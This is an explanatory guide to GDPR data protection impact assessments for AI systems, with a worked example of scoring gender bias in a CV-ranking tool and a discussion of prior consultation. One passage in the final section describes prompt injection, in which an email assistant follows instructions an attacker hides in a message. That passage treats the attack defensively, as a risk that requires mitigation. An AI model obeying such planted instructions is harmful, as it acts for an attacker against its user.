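# Data protection impact assessments for AI under Article 35 of the GDPR

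## What a DPIA is and when an AI system needs one

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the European Union's main law on the use of personal data. It has applied since 25 May 2018, and the United Kingdom kept a close copy, the UK GDPR, after leaving the EU. Personal data means any information relating to an identified or identifiable living person, whom the law calls the data subject. Processing means anything an organisation does with such data, including collecting it, training a model on it or producing an output about someone. Most AI systems that deal with people therefore come under the GDPR, through their training sets, the prompts users type or the scores the systems produce.

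Most of the duties fall on the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to process the data. A processor handles data on a controller's behalf. A bank that sends loan files to a hosted language model is the controller, and the host is normally its processor. If the host also keeps the files to train its own models, it becomes a controller for that training. Article 9 protects special categories of data more strictly, including data on health, ethnic origin and political opinions, and biometric data used to identify someone. National supervisory authorities, such as France's CNIL and the UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), enforce the rules.

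A data protection impact assessment (DPIA) is the documented assessment that Article 35 requires a controller to carry out before it starts high-risk processing. The main guidance on when the duty applies is the Article 29 Working Party's *Guidelines on Data Protection Impact Assessment (DPIA)* (2017), known as WP248. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) replaced the Working Party, a group of EU data protection regulators, in 2018 and endorsed the guidelines. The guidelines define a risk as an event and its consequences, which the controller rates by severity and likelihood. The controller must assess risks to people's "rights and freedoms". These are primarily privacy and data protection, but the guidelines also list free speech, freedom of movement and the prohibition of discrimination. A controller that skips a mandatory DPIA risks a fine of up to €10 million or 2 per cent of worldwide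 turnover, whichever is higher.

An organisation that buys an AI system is still responsible for any DPIA its use requires. The vendor can write a DPIA for its product, and the Article 29 Working Party considered this useful. It gave the example of smart-meter manufacturers and the utilities that install their meters. The utility must still assess its own use of the meters, just as an employer that licenses a CV-ranking tool must assess its own use of the tool.

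### The general rule and the three named cases

Article 35(1) requires a controller to carry out a DPIA where a type of processing is "likely to result in a high risk" to people's rights and freedoms, given its nature, scope, context and purposes. It mentions new technologies in particular, but using one does not trigger the duty by itself.

Whether a system needs a DPIA depends on its inherent risk, which is the risk before any of the extra measures that a DPIA might propose. The Article 29 Working Party wrote that processing with several risk factors is likely to need a DPIA whatever measures the controller has in mind. So a company cannot skip the DPIA because it expects pseudonymising its training data to make the risk low. It has to assess whether pseudonymisation lowers the risk as part of the DPIA.

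Article 35(3) names three cases that always need one:

- (a) a systematic and extensive evaluation of people's personal aspects, "based on automated processing, including profiling", that feeds decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, such as a model that scores loan applicants;
- (b) large-scale processing of special category data or of data on criminal convictions and offences, such as a diagnostic model that a hospital group trains on patient records;
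- (c) large-scale systematic monitoring of a publicly accessible area, such as video analytics across a city's railway stations.

The wording of (a) matters a good deal for AI, because it lacks the word "solely". Article 22, the GDPR's separate rule on automated decisions, restricts only decisions based *solely* on automated processing. Take a tool that ranks job applicants for a recruiter who reads the ranking and then chooses. The recruiter's part may take the decision outside Article 22. It does not take the tool outside Article 35(3)(a), which requires only that the evaluation rest on automated processing and that decisions rest on the evaluation. Controllers who treat a human in the loop as an exit from both rules have misread the second one. (The EU's Court of Justice has since narrowed the gap from the other side. In its 2023 SCHUFA judgment it held that producing a credit score is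 itself an automated decision under Article 22 if a lender draws strongly on the score.)

The scope of (a) is open to argument because "extensive" has no threshold. A vendor might say that a tool which reads one CV does not evaluate anyone extensively. That argument seldom settles whether a DPIA is needed, because the three cases are only examples and other processing can still be high-risk under the general rule.

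### The nine criteria

The Article 29 Working Party set out nine criteria for deciding whether a DPIA is needed in cases that Article 35(3) does not clearly settle. The AI examples here are illustrations, as most of the examples in the 2017 guidelines involve older technology.

1. Evaluation or scoring, including profiling and prediction. Example: a model that predicts which employees will resign.
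2. Automated decision-making with legal or similarly significant effect. Example: a system that suspends couriers' accounts. Processing with little or no effect on people does not count.
3. Systematic monitoring, which people may not notice or be able to avoid. Example: cameras that follow shoppers through a mall and analyse their movements.
4. Sensitive data or data of a highly personal nature. This goes beyond Article 9 to location, financial data, emails and diaries. Example: an AI assistant with access to a user's mailbox.
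5. Data processed on a large scale. The GDPR gives no number. The relevant factors are how many people are involved (in absolute terms or as a share of the population), how much data and of how many kinds, for how long and over what area. Example: a web scrape for training a language model.
6. Matching or combining datasets in a way that goes beyond what people would reasonably expect. Example: a fraud model that joins tax, housing and energy records.
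7. Data concerning vulnerable data subjects, meaning children, patients, asylum seekers, employees and anyone else on the weak side of a power imbalance. Example: a homework tutor for schoolchildren.
8. Innovative use of technology, or new technological or organisational solutions. Example: emotion recognition in a call centre. The guidelines' own example is fingerprint and face recognition combined for access control.
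9. Processing that in itself prevents people from exercising a right or using a service or contract. Example: a face-matching check that an applicant must pass to open a bank account.

As a rule of thumb, processing that meets two criteria needs a DPIA in most cases, and meeting one is sometimes enough. There are exceptions. An individual doctor's handling of patient records meets two criteria, sensitive data and vulnerable people, but the guidelines list it as an example that does not require a DPIA. Recital 91 of the GDPR covers this case, and the reason is its small scale. The criteria also overlap. The Article 29 Working Party used a bank that checks customers against a credit database to illustrate both the first criterion and the ninth, so a single activity can count twice. The count is a screening device, and a controller who reaches two should consider what the two criteria have in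 common before relying on it.

A controller may conclude that its processing is not high-risk even though it matches the criteria. It must then justify that conclusion in writing and record the views of its data protection officer, the in-house adviser many organisations must appoint. The Article 29 Working Party recommended doing a DPIA in doubtful cases.

### When a controller is exempt

The guidelines recognise four exemptions besides processing that is not high-risk. The first applies when a DPIA already exists for very similar processing. For instance, several municipalities that each install the same kind of CCTV can share one DPIA, and a railway operator can cover all its stations with one. For AI, the context and purpose must be similar as well as the software. A law firm's DPIA for a transcription model is of little help to a hospital that uses the same model for consultations.

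Article 35(10) provides the second exemption. It applies when the processing rests on a legal obligation or a public task, a law regulates the specific operation, and the legislature carried out a DPIA when it made that law, unless the member state requires another one. Public bodies that run scoring systems will be tempted to rely on it. However, the Article 29 Working Party warned that the law as passed may differ from the proposal the legislature assessed, and that technical details may be missing when the law is adopted. For a machine-learning system, those details will nearly always be missing because nobody has trained the model yet.

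Article 35(5) lets a supervisory authority publish a list of processing that needs no DPIA. The CNIL's list covers routine personnel management at employers with fewer than 250 staff, unless it involves profiling, so the list excludes most AI tools for human resources.

The fourth exemption covers processing that an authority checked before May 2018 and that has not changed since. Few AI systems can still qualify. A new technology, a new purpose or a change in the effects of automated decisions can make a DPIA necessary for processing that did not need one before, so a firm that adds a language model to an old customer database has to check again whether it needs a DPIA.

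### Three cases

Suppose a company trains a chatbot on public social media posts. The guidelines give a similar example, gathering public social media data to generate profiles, and list four criteria that it meets: scoring, large scale, combined datasets and sensitive data. A chatbot developer can fairly dispute two of these. Scoring may not apply, because the developer is not building profiles. "Matching" is debatable too, because the developer pools posts from many sites without linking any one person's records. But that criterion also covers combining datasets, and few people who posted a holiday story in 2014 expected a model to learn from it. Large scale and sensitive data still apply, since posts at that volume will reveal health, religion and politics. The posts being public does not settle the question, because public availability is only a factor in the assessment where people could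 expect the further use. These two criteria are enough to require a DPIA, and children among the posters would add a third.

The same developer may also fall directly under Article 35(3)(b), which covers large-scale processing of special category data. The text contains no exception for accidental processing, so the counter-argument that those data are in the training set by accident looks weak.

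It is much easier to tell that AI monitoring of employees needs a DPIA. The guidelines give the example of a company that systematically monitors its employees' workstations and internet activity, which meets two criteria even without AI: systematic monitoring and vulnerable data subjects. Software that also ranks staff by productivity meets a third, scoring, and if the ranking determines shifts or dismissals, it meets a fourth, automated decisions with significant effects.

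The guidelines give an online shop for vintage car parts as an example of processing that is unlikely to need a DPIA. The shop shows adverts for parts, using limited profiling based on what visitors viewed or bought on its own website. It meets only one criterion, evaluation or scoring, and the stakes are trivial. Suppose the shop replaces its hand-written rules with a machine-learning recommender. If AI counts as innovative technology, the shop now meets two criteria and, by the rule of thumb, needs a DPIA, even though the stakes are still trivial.

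The innovation criterion exists because the personal and social consequences of a new technology may be unknown, so a system doesn't meet it just by being AI. Lenders have scored applicants with statistical models for decades, and product recommenders are nearly as familiar. An agent that reads someone's messages and acts on their accounts would meet the criterion, as would a familiar model in an unfamiliar setting, because the criterion covers innovative *use* as well as new technology. A controller can judge this better by asking whether anyone has seen how the technique behaves on these people in this setting. Someone has in the case of the car parts shop, which therefore meets only one criterion, but that is still not true of most generative AI used in decisions about people. The question decides fewer cases than the debate over it suggests, since an AI system with serious effects on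 people will usually meet two of the other eight criteria.

### How national lists treat AI

Article 35(4) requires each supervisory authority to publish a list of processing that needs a DPIA. Each of the three lists compared here covers AI differently.

The innovative technology entry on the ICO's list expressly includes artificial intelligence, machine learning and deep learning, but it applies only in combination with another of the nine criteria. On that wording, the car parts recommender appears to need a DPIA. The ICO's separate guidance on AI supports this reading, since it treats the great majority of AI uses as high-risk.

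The joint conference of Germany's data protection authorities, the DSK, gave AI its own entry on its list of processing that requires a DPIA. The entry covers the use of AI on personal data to steer interaction with people or to evaluate personal aspects of them, with AI customer support as the example. It depends on what the system does, not on whether the technology is new, so it will still apply when AI is ordinary. It is also broad enough to cover a support chatbot that answers questions about parcel deliveries.

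The CNIL's 2018 list covers AI through its uses, such as profiling for human resources, constant monitoring of employees, or profiling that draws on outside data, but has no entry for AI as such. Of the three regulators, the CNIL draws the finest distinctions about which AI counts as innovative. Under its 2024 guidance on AI development, deep learning can meet the innovation criterion because its risks are less well understood, but techniques with years of real-world use do not, so using AI is not automatically innovative. A company with the same customer-service bot in all three countries could therefore find it on the list in Germany, on the list in Britain if a second criterion applies, and on no list in France, where the company would have to assess the bot against the nine criteria itself.

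These differences remained after the EDPB tried to make the national lists more consistent. In September 2018 it issued opinions on 22 draft lists, including these three countries'. It asked authorities to make clear that their lists are based on the 2017 guidelines and are not exhaustive. Where a draft treated biometric data, genetic data or innovative technology as enough on its own to require a DPIA, the EDPB asked the authority to require at least one further criterion. The combination rule in the ICO's entry reflects that position. The EDPB did not ask for identical lists, and processing that is not on a list may still need a DPIA under the general rule in Article 35(1).

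### The pending reform

The European Commission wants to replace the national lists with EU-wide ones. Its Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law from November 2025, would keep the triggers in Article 35(1) and (3) but rewrite the paragraphs on lists. The Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026), a February draft that marks changes to the Commission's wording, reproduces the proposal for one EU list of processing that needs a DPIA and another of processing that does not. The second list, currently optional, would become compulsory. The EDPB would prepare both lists, a common template and a common methodology within nine months of the regulation's entry into application. The Commission would then review them, change them where it saw fit and adopt them. National lists would stay valid until the EU lists were adopted.

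In their joint opinion of February 2026, the EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), who oversees the EU's own institutions, supported common lists and a common template. They objected more sharply to the Commission's proposal that information should not count as personal data for an organisation that cannot itself identify the person. *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* (White, 2026) reports that they opposed this clause because of its implications for pseudonymised data. The clause could have affected DPIAs more than any list, since a company whose training data are not "personal" does not need a DPIA. Without waiting for the law, the EDPB's members unanimously adopted a template in March and put it out for eight weeks of consultation (EDPB, 2026).

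In the Council, which represents the member states' governments, the dispute over DPIAs has been about who has the final say on the lists, template and methodology. The February draft moved that power from the Commission to the EDPB. The Council of the EU's *EU Council Omnibus Third Compromise text May 27 2026* (2026) lets the Commission adopt the template, but in the form the EDPB has given it. Under these drafts, independent regulators rather than the EU's executive would decide which uses of AI go on the high-risk list. The Council agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026 and announced it in the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). White's account of the agreed text covers AI training, cookies, incident reporting and the definition of personal data, which the governments left unchanged, but does not mention DPIAs. The May draft is therefore a guide to the Council's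 position on DPIAs, and would need checking against the mandate itself, Council document 14756/26.

Under the February draft, the DPIA threshold would also affect who receives privacy information. Some controllers with a direct and limited relationship to their customers could stop giving them the usual privacy information, provided that the processing is not likely to be high-risk. If one of these controllers wrongly decided that its processing fell below the threshold, its customers would go without both that information and a DPIA.

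The European Parliament has no position yet, and negotiations between the institutions cannot begin without one. *Ranking* (2026), by the Austrian privacy group noyb, analysed more than 1,000 amendments from members on the GDPR and ePrivacy parts alone. Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026) reported in October that Parliament's position was due in February, but that date now looks doubtful. *Digital Omnibus* (2026), by the Swedish business federation Svenskt Näringsliv, reported on 7 December that talks in Parliament had paused after a split inside its largest group, the centre-right EPP. The national lists still apply to any AI project starting now.

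None of this will apply in the UK. An earlier government's Data Protection and Digital Information Bill would have replaced the DPIA with a lighter "assessment of high risk processing", but the bill lapsed with the 2024 general election. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 left the DPIA duty in place. It replaced Article 22 with rules that allow solely automated decisions more freely, subject to safeguards and with tighter limits where special category data are involved. A British lender that automates its loan decisions now faces fewer restrictions than under the old Article 22, but it must still carry out a DPIA before it starts.

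## Writing the assessment for an AI system

Article 35(7) requires a DPIA to contain at least a systematic description of the processing and its purposes, an assessment of necessity and proportionality, an assessment of the risks to data subjects, and the measures that will address those risks and demonstrate compliance. The GDPR prescribes no format. The closest thing to a standard format is the EDPB's *Template [2026] for Data Protection Impact Assessment (‘DPIA’)* (2026). The consultation on this draft closed on 9 June and, according to Hayes Solicitors' *EDPB Publish Template DPIA*, the board then began reviewing the responses. The board had published no final version by December 2026.

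The template is optional, but according to the EDPB's *Enhancing compliance and consistency* (2026), every national authority will take steps to adopt the final version, either as its only template or as a model that national templates must fit. A controller that follows the draft now is therefore unlikely to waste the effort.

The draft has no dedicated field for AI. CEDPO (2026), a European confederation of data protection officers' associations, asked the EDPB to add a short prompt on the subject. The DPD en xarxa's *DPIA-FRIA Model Template*, from a Catalan network of such officers, already has a section for describing the AI system and another on the lawfulness of training it. Anyone using the EDPB's draft has to bring in the AI content from other guidance:

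- The EDPS's *Guidance for Risk Management of Artificial Intelligence systems* (2025) is addressed to EU institutions, which have their own data protection regulation, but its technical advice applies equally well to a company.
- The EDPB's *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026), a July consultation version, cover private organisations that scrape training data or reuse a scraped dataset.
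- In the UK, the current edition is version 2.0.17 of the ICO's *Guidance on AI and Data Protection* (2023). The ICO put it under review after the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, and the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026), a November report on online advertising, still lists new guidance on AI and automated decisions as forthcoming.

The following example shows how the steps fit together. A retailer receives thousands of applications for shop jobs and wants to buy a tool that ranks CVs. The retailer and all its figures are invented.

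### Describing the processing

Training a model and using it are different kinds of processing, usually of different people's data. The vendor trained the ranking model on CVs and hiring decisions from earlier clients, and the retailer will run it on its own applicants. The data source, the legal basis and often the controller also differ. The template has a row for each purpose, and the EDPB expects a legal basis for each. If the retailer also fine-tunes the model on its own past hires, that training needs another row, with the retailer as controller. If the vendor wants to keep the applicants' CVs to improve its product, the retailer should record this under secondary uses.

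In its chapter on DPIAs, *What are the accountability and governance implications of AI?*, the ICO asks where the data come from, how many people are involved and how far they would expect the processing. Scraped training data need more explanation. The EDPB suggests that developers consider synthetic data first, define precise collection criteria, and exclude websites that clearly oppose scraping. It also recommends using reliable sources, timestamping the data and validating them before training to ensure accuracy. A developer that downloads a dataset someone else scraped must address these points too.

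The ICO also wants the description to explain any margin of error that could affect fairness. One overall accuracy figure is not enough, because a tool can be accurate on average but inaccurate for one group. The retailer also has to ask what the vendor compared the tool's rankings with. If "accurate" means that the tool agrees with past recruiters, a model that copies their preference for men will look accurate. The retailer will meet any unsuitable people the tool shortlists, but it will find out that the tool rejects suitable people only if it tests for this.

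Many DPIAs for CV-screening tools will contain the sentence "a recruiter makes the final decision". Suppose a retailer tests its tool on 10,000 past applications and it shortlists 1,760. If recruiters open only the shortlisted CVs, nobody reviews the other 8,240, and the sentence is false for those applicants. Wiggin's *Automated decision making ICO consults on guidance* reports that the ICO's draft guidance treats a decision as solely automated if it has no meaningful human involvement. A useful entry would state how many CVs each recruiter handles, how long they have for each, whether they can see the CVs below the cut and how often they overrule the tool.

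(The test is itself processing of personal data. The retailer therefore needs a first version of the DPIA that covers the test before it runs one, and updates it with the results.)

### What to get from the supplier

The retailer cannot write much of this without the vendor. The EDPS lists the documentation that should exist for an AI system:

- the type of model and why the developer chose it;
- where the training data came from and why they suit the task;
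- how the system behaves and how accurate it is for different groups;
- its potential biases and what the developer did about them;
- its limitations, including what users should not expect of it.

A processor must help the controller with the DPIA. A vendor that only licenses software and never handles the customer's data has no such duty under the GDPR, so the customer has to use the contract to get the information it needs for the assessment. The Article 29 Working Party accepted that suppliers may protect trade secrets and security details while sharing useful information. A supplier can reasonably withhold a model's source code on those grounds, but they are a poor reason to withhold its error rates for women.

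The EDPS advises institutions to evaluate the risks before they commit any budget, and to put their requirements into the call for tenders. A customer that waits until after signing to ask for accuracy figures by group has little leverage. Local Government Lawyer's *ICO sets out plans for statutory AI code of practice* reports that the ICO plans guidance on buying AI tools, but UK buyers do not have it yet.

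The customer also needs a way to find out why the system produces its results. The EDPS distinguishes interpretable models, whose workings a person can follow, from opaque models whose individual outputs a tool can still explain. One such tool, SHAP, estimates how much each input contributed to a result. The retailer could use it to discover that career breaks push applicants down the ranking.

### Necessity and proportionality

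The ICO expects evidence of a problem and a reasoned argument that AI is a sensible solution to it, beyond the fact that the technology is available. The EDPB asks controllers to show that the processing works and is the least intrusive option, with evidence about the alternatives they considered. The retailer's alternatives might include a short form about shift availability and the right to work, or software that extracts qualifications without ranking anyone. If the form alone cuts 10,000 applications to a number that recruiters can read, the ranking tool is unnecessary, and its assessment should stop there because processing must be necessary before it can be proportionate.

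If the tool passes that test, the retailer weighs its benefits against its effects on applicants, including those of bias and error. Where AI replaces or supplements human judgement, the ICO suggests documenting how the project could compare the accuracy of the two. The comparison can favour the tool as well as count against it, since tired recruiters also make biased and inconsistent decisions.

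The ICO wants organisations to record trade-offs, for example between statistical accuracy and collecting less data. Testing for bias involves a similar trade-off. To compare the tool's results for men and women, the retailer has to know each applicant's sex, which the tool does not need for ranking. The retailer can collect that information for testing only and keep it from recruiters. Testing for ethnic bias is harder, because ethnic origin is special category data and the retailer needs an Article 9 exception to use it.

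### Threats by design and threats from failure

The EDPB divides threats to people between two parts of its template. Section 3.1 covers threats that the processing poses "even if everything works exactly as designed" and everyone follows the rules, according to the EDPB's *Template [2026] for Data Protection Impact Assessment (‘DPIA’) Explainer* (2026). Section 4.1.a covers malfunctions, accidents and attacks, such as a software bug, a wrongly set access right or ransomware. In that section, the controller must consider at least unauthorised access to data, unwanted changes to data and loss of data, which the 2017 guidelines also single out.

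A biased ranking can belong in section 3.1 or section 4.1.a, depending on what causes the bias. Suppose the model ranks men higher because it learned from years of hiring in which managers preferred them. The software is working as designed and nobody has attacked it, so the threat belongs in section 3.1. If the bias arises because a faulty file reader loses the work history of applicants who have changed their surname, most of whom are women, it is a malfunction and belongs in section 4.1.a. The vendor can repair the file reader with a few lines of code, but to remove the learned preference it has to change the training data, the inputs or what the model predicts.

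The boundary between sections 3.1 and 4.1.a is not entirely clear. The explainer also assigns to section 4.1.a cases where something goes wrong in the design, so the retailer could argue that the bias belongs there because nobody intended it. The bias fits better in section 3.1, because a model that meets its specification has not malfunctioned and the explainer names "wrong design" as a source of section 3.1 threats. CEDPO warned that business teams may find the split redundant or too complex. It is still worth keeping for AI, because a team that thinks only about attacks and failures can fill several pages without asking how the system affects people when it works as designed.

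### Scoring the risk and choosing measures

The controller then brings the threats from both sections into one table and rates each resulting risk, usually by multiplying likelihood by severity. The EDPB leaves the scale and the acceptance limit to the controller, which has to explain them. The first score, called the inherent risk, already takes account of the measures the controller planned from the start. The controller adds further measures where this risk is too high, then scores the risk that remains.

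The retailer scores severity and likelihood from 1 to 4 and accepts a risk of up to 8. It gives a serious but recoverable loss, such as missing out on a job, a severity of 3. It bases likelihood on the share of women who miss out among those who would reach the shortlist if the tool selected women at the same rate as men. A share above 25% scores 4, 10% to 25% scores 3, 1% to 10% scores 2, and anything lower scores 1.

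The 10,000 test applications came from 6,000 men and 4,000 women. The tool shortlisted 20 per cent of the men and 14 per cent of the women, so the women's rate was 0.70 times the men's. At the men's rate, it would have shortlisted 800 women, 240 more than the 560 it did shortlist. The risk scores 3 × 4 = 12, which is over the limit.

The gap alone does not prove bias, because the women might have had less relevant experience. The retailer has recruiters grade a sample of CVs with names and other signs of sex removed, and they find no such difference. SHAP shows that career breaks and part-time work lower an applicant's score. The vendor retrains the model without those inputs and with more balanced data, and the retailer repeats the test.

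| | Women shortlisted | Female rate | Ratio to male rate | Shortfall | Severity × likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before mitigation | 560 | 14% | 0.70 | 240 | 3 × 4 = 12 |
| After mitigation | 740 | 18.5% | 0.925 | 60 | 3 × 2 = 6 |

The shortfall is now 7.5 per cent of the 800, which lowers the likelihood to 2. Severity stays at 3, since missing out on a job is as bad for each of the 60 women as it was for each of the 240, and the new score is below the limit. With this many applicants, chance alone would almost never produce the original gap of six percentage points, but it would produce a gap of 1.5 points or more about 6 per cent of the time. The retailer therefore cannot be sure that the remaining gap reflects bias and has to keep measuring it.

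The result also depends on how the retailer defined likelihood. If it had asked how likely the tool was to cause at least one woman to lose her place, the answer would still be close to certain and the score would still be 12.

A worse flaw of multiplication is that it can give a severe but unlikely harm a low score. Suppose one applicant is hiding from a violent former partner, and a data breach could reveal her address. The retailer rates this risk 4 for severity and 1 for likelihood, so it scores 4, half the limit and less than the remaining bias. Yet the EDPB warns in a footnote to the template that a risk may be unacceptable if its potential severity is very high, however unlikely the event is. The Article 29 Working Party gave a breach that threatens someone's life as an example of an unacceptable residual risk.

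A grid can avoid this problem. The EDPS reproduces one with four levels of likelihood and four of severity, in which the gravest harms are a "very high" risk even when they are unlikely. The retailer's remaining bias, with severity 3 and likelihood 2, is a "high" risk on this grid, although it passes under the retailer's own formula. The EDPB lets the retailer use either method, but the choice matters because a controller must consult the regulator if the residual risk is high. Controllers should therefore choose the method and the limit before they score anything, and look separately at every risk with the highest severity. They should also put the evidence beside each score, because readers can challenge a figure such as "60 women" much more easily than a score of "6".

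The template has boxes for marking each measure as "planned", "partially implemented" or "implemented". The EDPB reserves "implemented" for measures that have been shown to work in live operation. The retailer's score of 6 is a forecast if it relies on a monthly check of rejected CVs that nobody has set up yet.

Generative models need some different measures. For those trained on scraped data, the EDPB suggests deleting or anonymising personal data as soon as possible and limiting memorisation, in which a model stores parts of its training data and can later reproduce them.

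### Advice, consultation and review

Article 35(2) requires the controller to seek the advice of its data protection officer, if it has one. The template has space for the advice and for what the controller did about it. CEDPO wants an explicit field for recording any decision to reject the advice and the reasons for it. It also warns against expecting the officer, whose role is to advise, to produce the DPIA alone. The controller is responsible for the assessment and needs people who understand the system and the business to help write it. The ICO wants officers involved from the earliest stages, so that their opinion does not surprise the controller just before launch.

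Article 35(9) requires the controller to seek the views of data subjects or their representatives "where appropriate". The Article 29 Working Party suggested surveys, studies or questions to staff representatives. It also wanted controllers to record their reasons for going against the views they received, or for not seeking any. The ICO accepts commercial confidentiality, security or impracticability as possible reasons not to consult, but otherwise expects consultation. The retailer does not know who its future applicants are, but it can survey recent ones or ask an organisation that helps people find work. A consent box on the application form does not count as consultation, because agreeing to processing is not the same as giving a view on it. The ICO suggests that controllers may want a plain-language version of the DPIA alongside the technical one, so that people understand what they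 are commenting on.

Under Article 35(11), the controller must review the processing where necessary, and at least when the risk changes. With AI, the risk can change without any decision by the controller. If the vendor retrains the model, the 18.5 per cent figure describes a version that the retailer no longer uses. The retailer's contract should therefore require notice of new versions, with time to repeat the test. Applicants change as well, and may start writing their CVs to suit the tool. Using the same rankings to choose staff for promotion would be a new purpose with different people and consequences, so the old assessment would not cover it. CEDPO has asked the EDPB for a section on such triggers for review, including the use of AI features.

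### Common mistakes

**One mistake is to list only security risks.** Section 3.1 is then empty or repeats section 4.1.a. The risk sources are hackers, lost laptops and careless employees, and nearly every measure is encryption or access control. A DPIA for the CV tool could cover all of this thoroughly without mentioning that the tool shortlists fewer women.

If an employer copies the DPIA for its recruitment software from the vendor, the text describes the product and would fit any of the vendor's customers. It omits the number of applicants, uses accuracy figures from the vendor's own test group, and describes human review as a software feature without explaining what the employer's recruiters do. The ICO sees no problem in reproducing a processor's flow diagram, but advises against copying large sections of the processor's literature.

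**Some controllers write the DPIA after launch.** The template has fields for the launch, completion and formal approval dates, so an accurately completed form will show this. If the dates are missing, other signs are that the DPIA dismisses the alternatives in a sentence because the contract is already signed, the data protection officer's advice is dated after the purchase, and the version log shows no change to the design. Controllers sometimes delay a DPIA because the system is still changing, but the Article 29 Working Party said that the need for later updates is not a valid reason to postpone one.

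## Deciding whether to proceed, and what regulators do about weak DPIAs

Once a controller has scored the remaining risks, it has to decide what happens to the project. The EDPB draft template offers four outcomes:

- rejected: the controller abandons the processing;
- consultation: the controller takes the project to the supervisory authority, because the residual risk is still high or because national law requires it;
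- approved: the residual risk is acceptable and the processing may start;
- conditionally approved: the processing may start only after the controller has met the conditions it lists.

In the explainer to the template, the EDPB (2026) lists several grounds for rejecting a project: unacceptable risks, failure of one of the required tests, or advice against it from the data protection officer, the data subjects or the regulator. A low risk score therefore does not justify proceeding with a project that fails the necessity test.

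Conditional approval will suit many AI projects, because their scores depend on measures that are not yet in place. The retailer buying the CV-ranking tool cannot start its monthly check of rejected CVs before launch, but it can make launch conditional on naming the recruiters who will do the check, setting aside their hours and writing the procedure. If it ticks "approved" instead, it may launch without the measure that justified the score.

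Under the draft, giving reasons for the decision is optional. A controller would be wise to give them anyway, since a regulator reviewing the file after a complaint will want to know why the project went ahead.

### When the remaining risk is too high

The Article 29 Working Party described residual risk as unacceptable in either of two cases. In the first, people may suffer significant or irreversible consequences that they cannot overcome, such as a threat to life, a layoff or financial jeopardy. In the second, it seems obvious that the risk will occur, for instance because the controller cannot limit how many people see the data or has left a well-known vulnerability unpatched.

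Both kinds arise with AI. A model that selects staff for redundancy can cause the layoff directly, without any data breach. An assistant that reads a user's email may be open to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a message and the model follows them. If the developer knows of the weakness and has no reliable defence, the case is much like the unpatched vulnerability. The developer could still lower the risk by restricting what the assistant can do, for example by requiring the user's approval before it sends anything.

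### How prior consultation works

Article 36 of the GDPR (*Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2016) requires the controller to consult the regulator before processing if the DPIA shows that the risk would be high "in the absence of measures" to reduce it. The Article 29 Working Party read the article together with recitals 84 and 94 and concluded that this duty applies only when the *residual* risk, the risk that remains after mitigation, is high. Regulators follow this reading. Read literally, the article could mean the risk before any mitigation, which would send nearly every mandatory DPIA to the regulator. Recital 84 also lets the controller consider available technology and cost, so a project may need consultation because the only effective safeguard is unaffordable.

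The controller sends the regulator:

- the full DPIA, even if it has published only a summary;
- the purposes and means of the processing;
- the safeguards for data subjects;
- the division of responsibilities between controllers and processors, where there are several;
- the data protection officer's contact details, if there is one;
- anything else the regulator requests.

In *Prior Consultation*, Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) asks for the same material and welcomes advance notice from controllers who expect to consult it.

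The regulator has up to eight weeks from receiving the request to respond, and can add six more if the processing is complex. It must tell the controller about an extension, with reasons, within a month of receiving the request. It can also suspend these periods while it waits for information. If a hospital applies on 1 March, the first deadline is 26 April and the extended one is 7 June. If the regulator then suspends the period for three weeks while the hospital obtains error rates from its vendor, the deadline moves to 28 June. A project team that discovers a high residual risk a month before launch will therefore probably have to postpone the launch.

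If the regulator thinks the processing would infringe the GDPR, in particular because the controller has not identified or reduced the risk well enough, it must give written advice. It may also use any of its powers under Article 58, which include warning the controller, ordering changes and banning the processing temporarily or permanently.

A regulator that sees no infringement does not have to send written advice, but its silence is not approval. Under recital 94, it can still intervene after the deadline, including by prohibiting the processing. Osiej and Czarnecki (2020) were therefore too optimistic when they wrote in *The requests for prior consultation*, a survey on a Polish data protection website, that consulting in effect removes the risk of a later finding of infringement. A controller that receives favourable advice and follows it is in a much better position than one that never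 asked, but it is protected only for the system it described. If its vendor replaces the model, the advice may no longer apply.

Under Article 36(5), national law may require controllers to consult the regulator, and to obtain its authorisation, for tasks in the public interest, including social protection and public health. This can apply even when the residual risk is not high, so a welfare agency in a country with such a law might have to submit its fraud-detection model even if its DPIA rates every risk as low. Where the law requires authorisation, the agency also has to wait for the regulator's approval, which is not required in ordinary prior consultation.

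### Why so few controllers consult

The controller assigns the risk score that decides whether it must consult the regulator. If the score is high, the controller must admit to the regulator in writing that the risk is serious, wait two to three months, and may then receive a ban. A slightly lower score avoids all of this, and the regulator will normally not see the DPIA unless it asks.

A controller can get a lower risk score without lying, because the score depends on the method used. The retailer's remaining bias passed under its own formula but was a "high" risk on the EDPS's grid. With the same evidence, the retailer can launch the tool under the first method, but under the second it must reduce the risk further, consult the supervisory authority or abandon the tool.

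The available counts are consistent with a strong incentive to avoid consultation. Osiej and Czarnecki asked regulators how many consultation requests they had received since the GDPR took effect in 2018. Finland reported 90, Croatia 35, Sweden 30, the UK 10, Latvia and Iceland 5 each, and Germany 1. The Polish regulator had not given advice on any request, partly because some of the letters it received were ordinary legal questions mislabelled as consultation requests.

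Osiej and Czarnecki attributed the low numbers in their survey to fear of fines. Finland had imposed 5 fines and received 90 requests, while Germany had imposed 26 and received one. But the UK had imposed only three and received 10 requests, and they conceded that they had too little data to establish a cause. Germany has about fifteen times Finland's population, so the gap between the two countries probably also reflects how each regulator handles and counts requests.

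More recently, the Swedish regulator, IMY, received 16 requests in 2023, 12 in 2024 and 13 in 2025, according to its annual report, *Årsredovisning 2025*. Nearly half of the 2025 requests concerned law enforcement, where the duty to consult is wider, leaving about seven from all the country's companies, hospitals and municipalities. The earlier figure of 30 works out at roughly 13 a year, so the spread of generative AI has had no visible effect on the total.

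IMY closed every case within the statutory time limit, yet the average case in 2024 took 102 days. The limit is eight weeks plus a possible six-week extension, or 98 days, so IMY must have paused it in at least some cases. Controllers should also allow time for such pauses.

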